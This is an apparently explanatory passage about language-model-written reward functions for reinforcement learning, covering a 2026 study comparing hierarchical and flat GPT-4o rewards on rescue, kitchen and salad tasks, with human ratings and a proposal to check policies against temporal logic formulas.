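*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write rewards for longer tasks in which the person also cares how the agent does the work. In one task, a rescue agent must deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another. An ordinary Markov reward can't depend on what the agent delivered last, so Qian and colleagues asked for two reward functions. One is for choosing the next subtask and takes the previous subtask as an additional input, and the other is for carrying out the chosen subtask.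 They compared this with a single, "flat" function.

| Task | Flat reward, fully as specified | Two-level reward, fully as specified |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Moving kitchen objects | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad | 10.0% | 92.9% |

These percentages cover only rewards that let the agent finish the basic task, and they come from small samples. The rescue figures correspond to 1 of 8 rewards and 9 of 13. The advantage is still large, and it arises for the same reason that reward machines are needed, which is that the reward has to depend on past events. When GPT-4o wrote a flat reward for the rescue task, it often referred to variables that didn't exist, such as the type of the last delivery.

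Qian and colleagues also asked 30 people to watch videos and rate, from 1 to 5, how well the agents followed the instructions. This is a good measure of intention because the raters didn't know which method had produced each agent. The rescue agents' overall ratings were 4.64 with the two-level reward and 3.46 with the flat one. The ratings for chopping order in the salad task were 4.47 and 1.70, respectively. The human test was also stricter than the programmed one. Of the two-level salad rewards, 92.9% reached the maximum programmed score, but only 71.4% led to agents that every rater gave full marks. Still, the raters judged the agents against a written instruction, so the study can't show whether the instruction left anything out.

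Neither of these studies trained an agent on a reward derived from a temporal formula. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, and Li, Klassen and colleagues didn't compare their methods with reward code from a language model either. So none of them shows whether temporal formulas or language-model reward code works better on the same task. A fair comparison would start both methods from the same English sentence, train the same kind of agent for the same number of steps, and test the results with a measure of the intended behavior that neither method had used.

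A temporal logic formula would be useful for comparing a policy's behavior with the intended goal, even if the agent was trained without one. Reward code scores each step but doesn't define success for a whole run, so when an agent misbehaves it is hard to tell whether the language model misinterpreted the stated goal or wrote a bad reward for the right goal. A designer can write the formula separately and use it only to check the finished policy on long runs.
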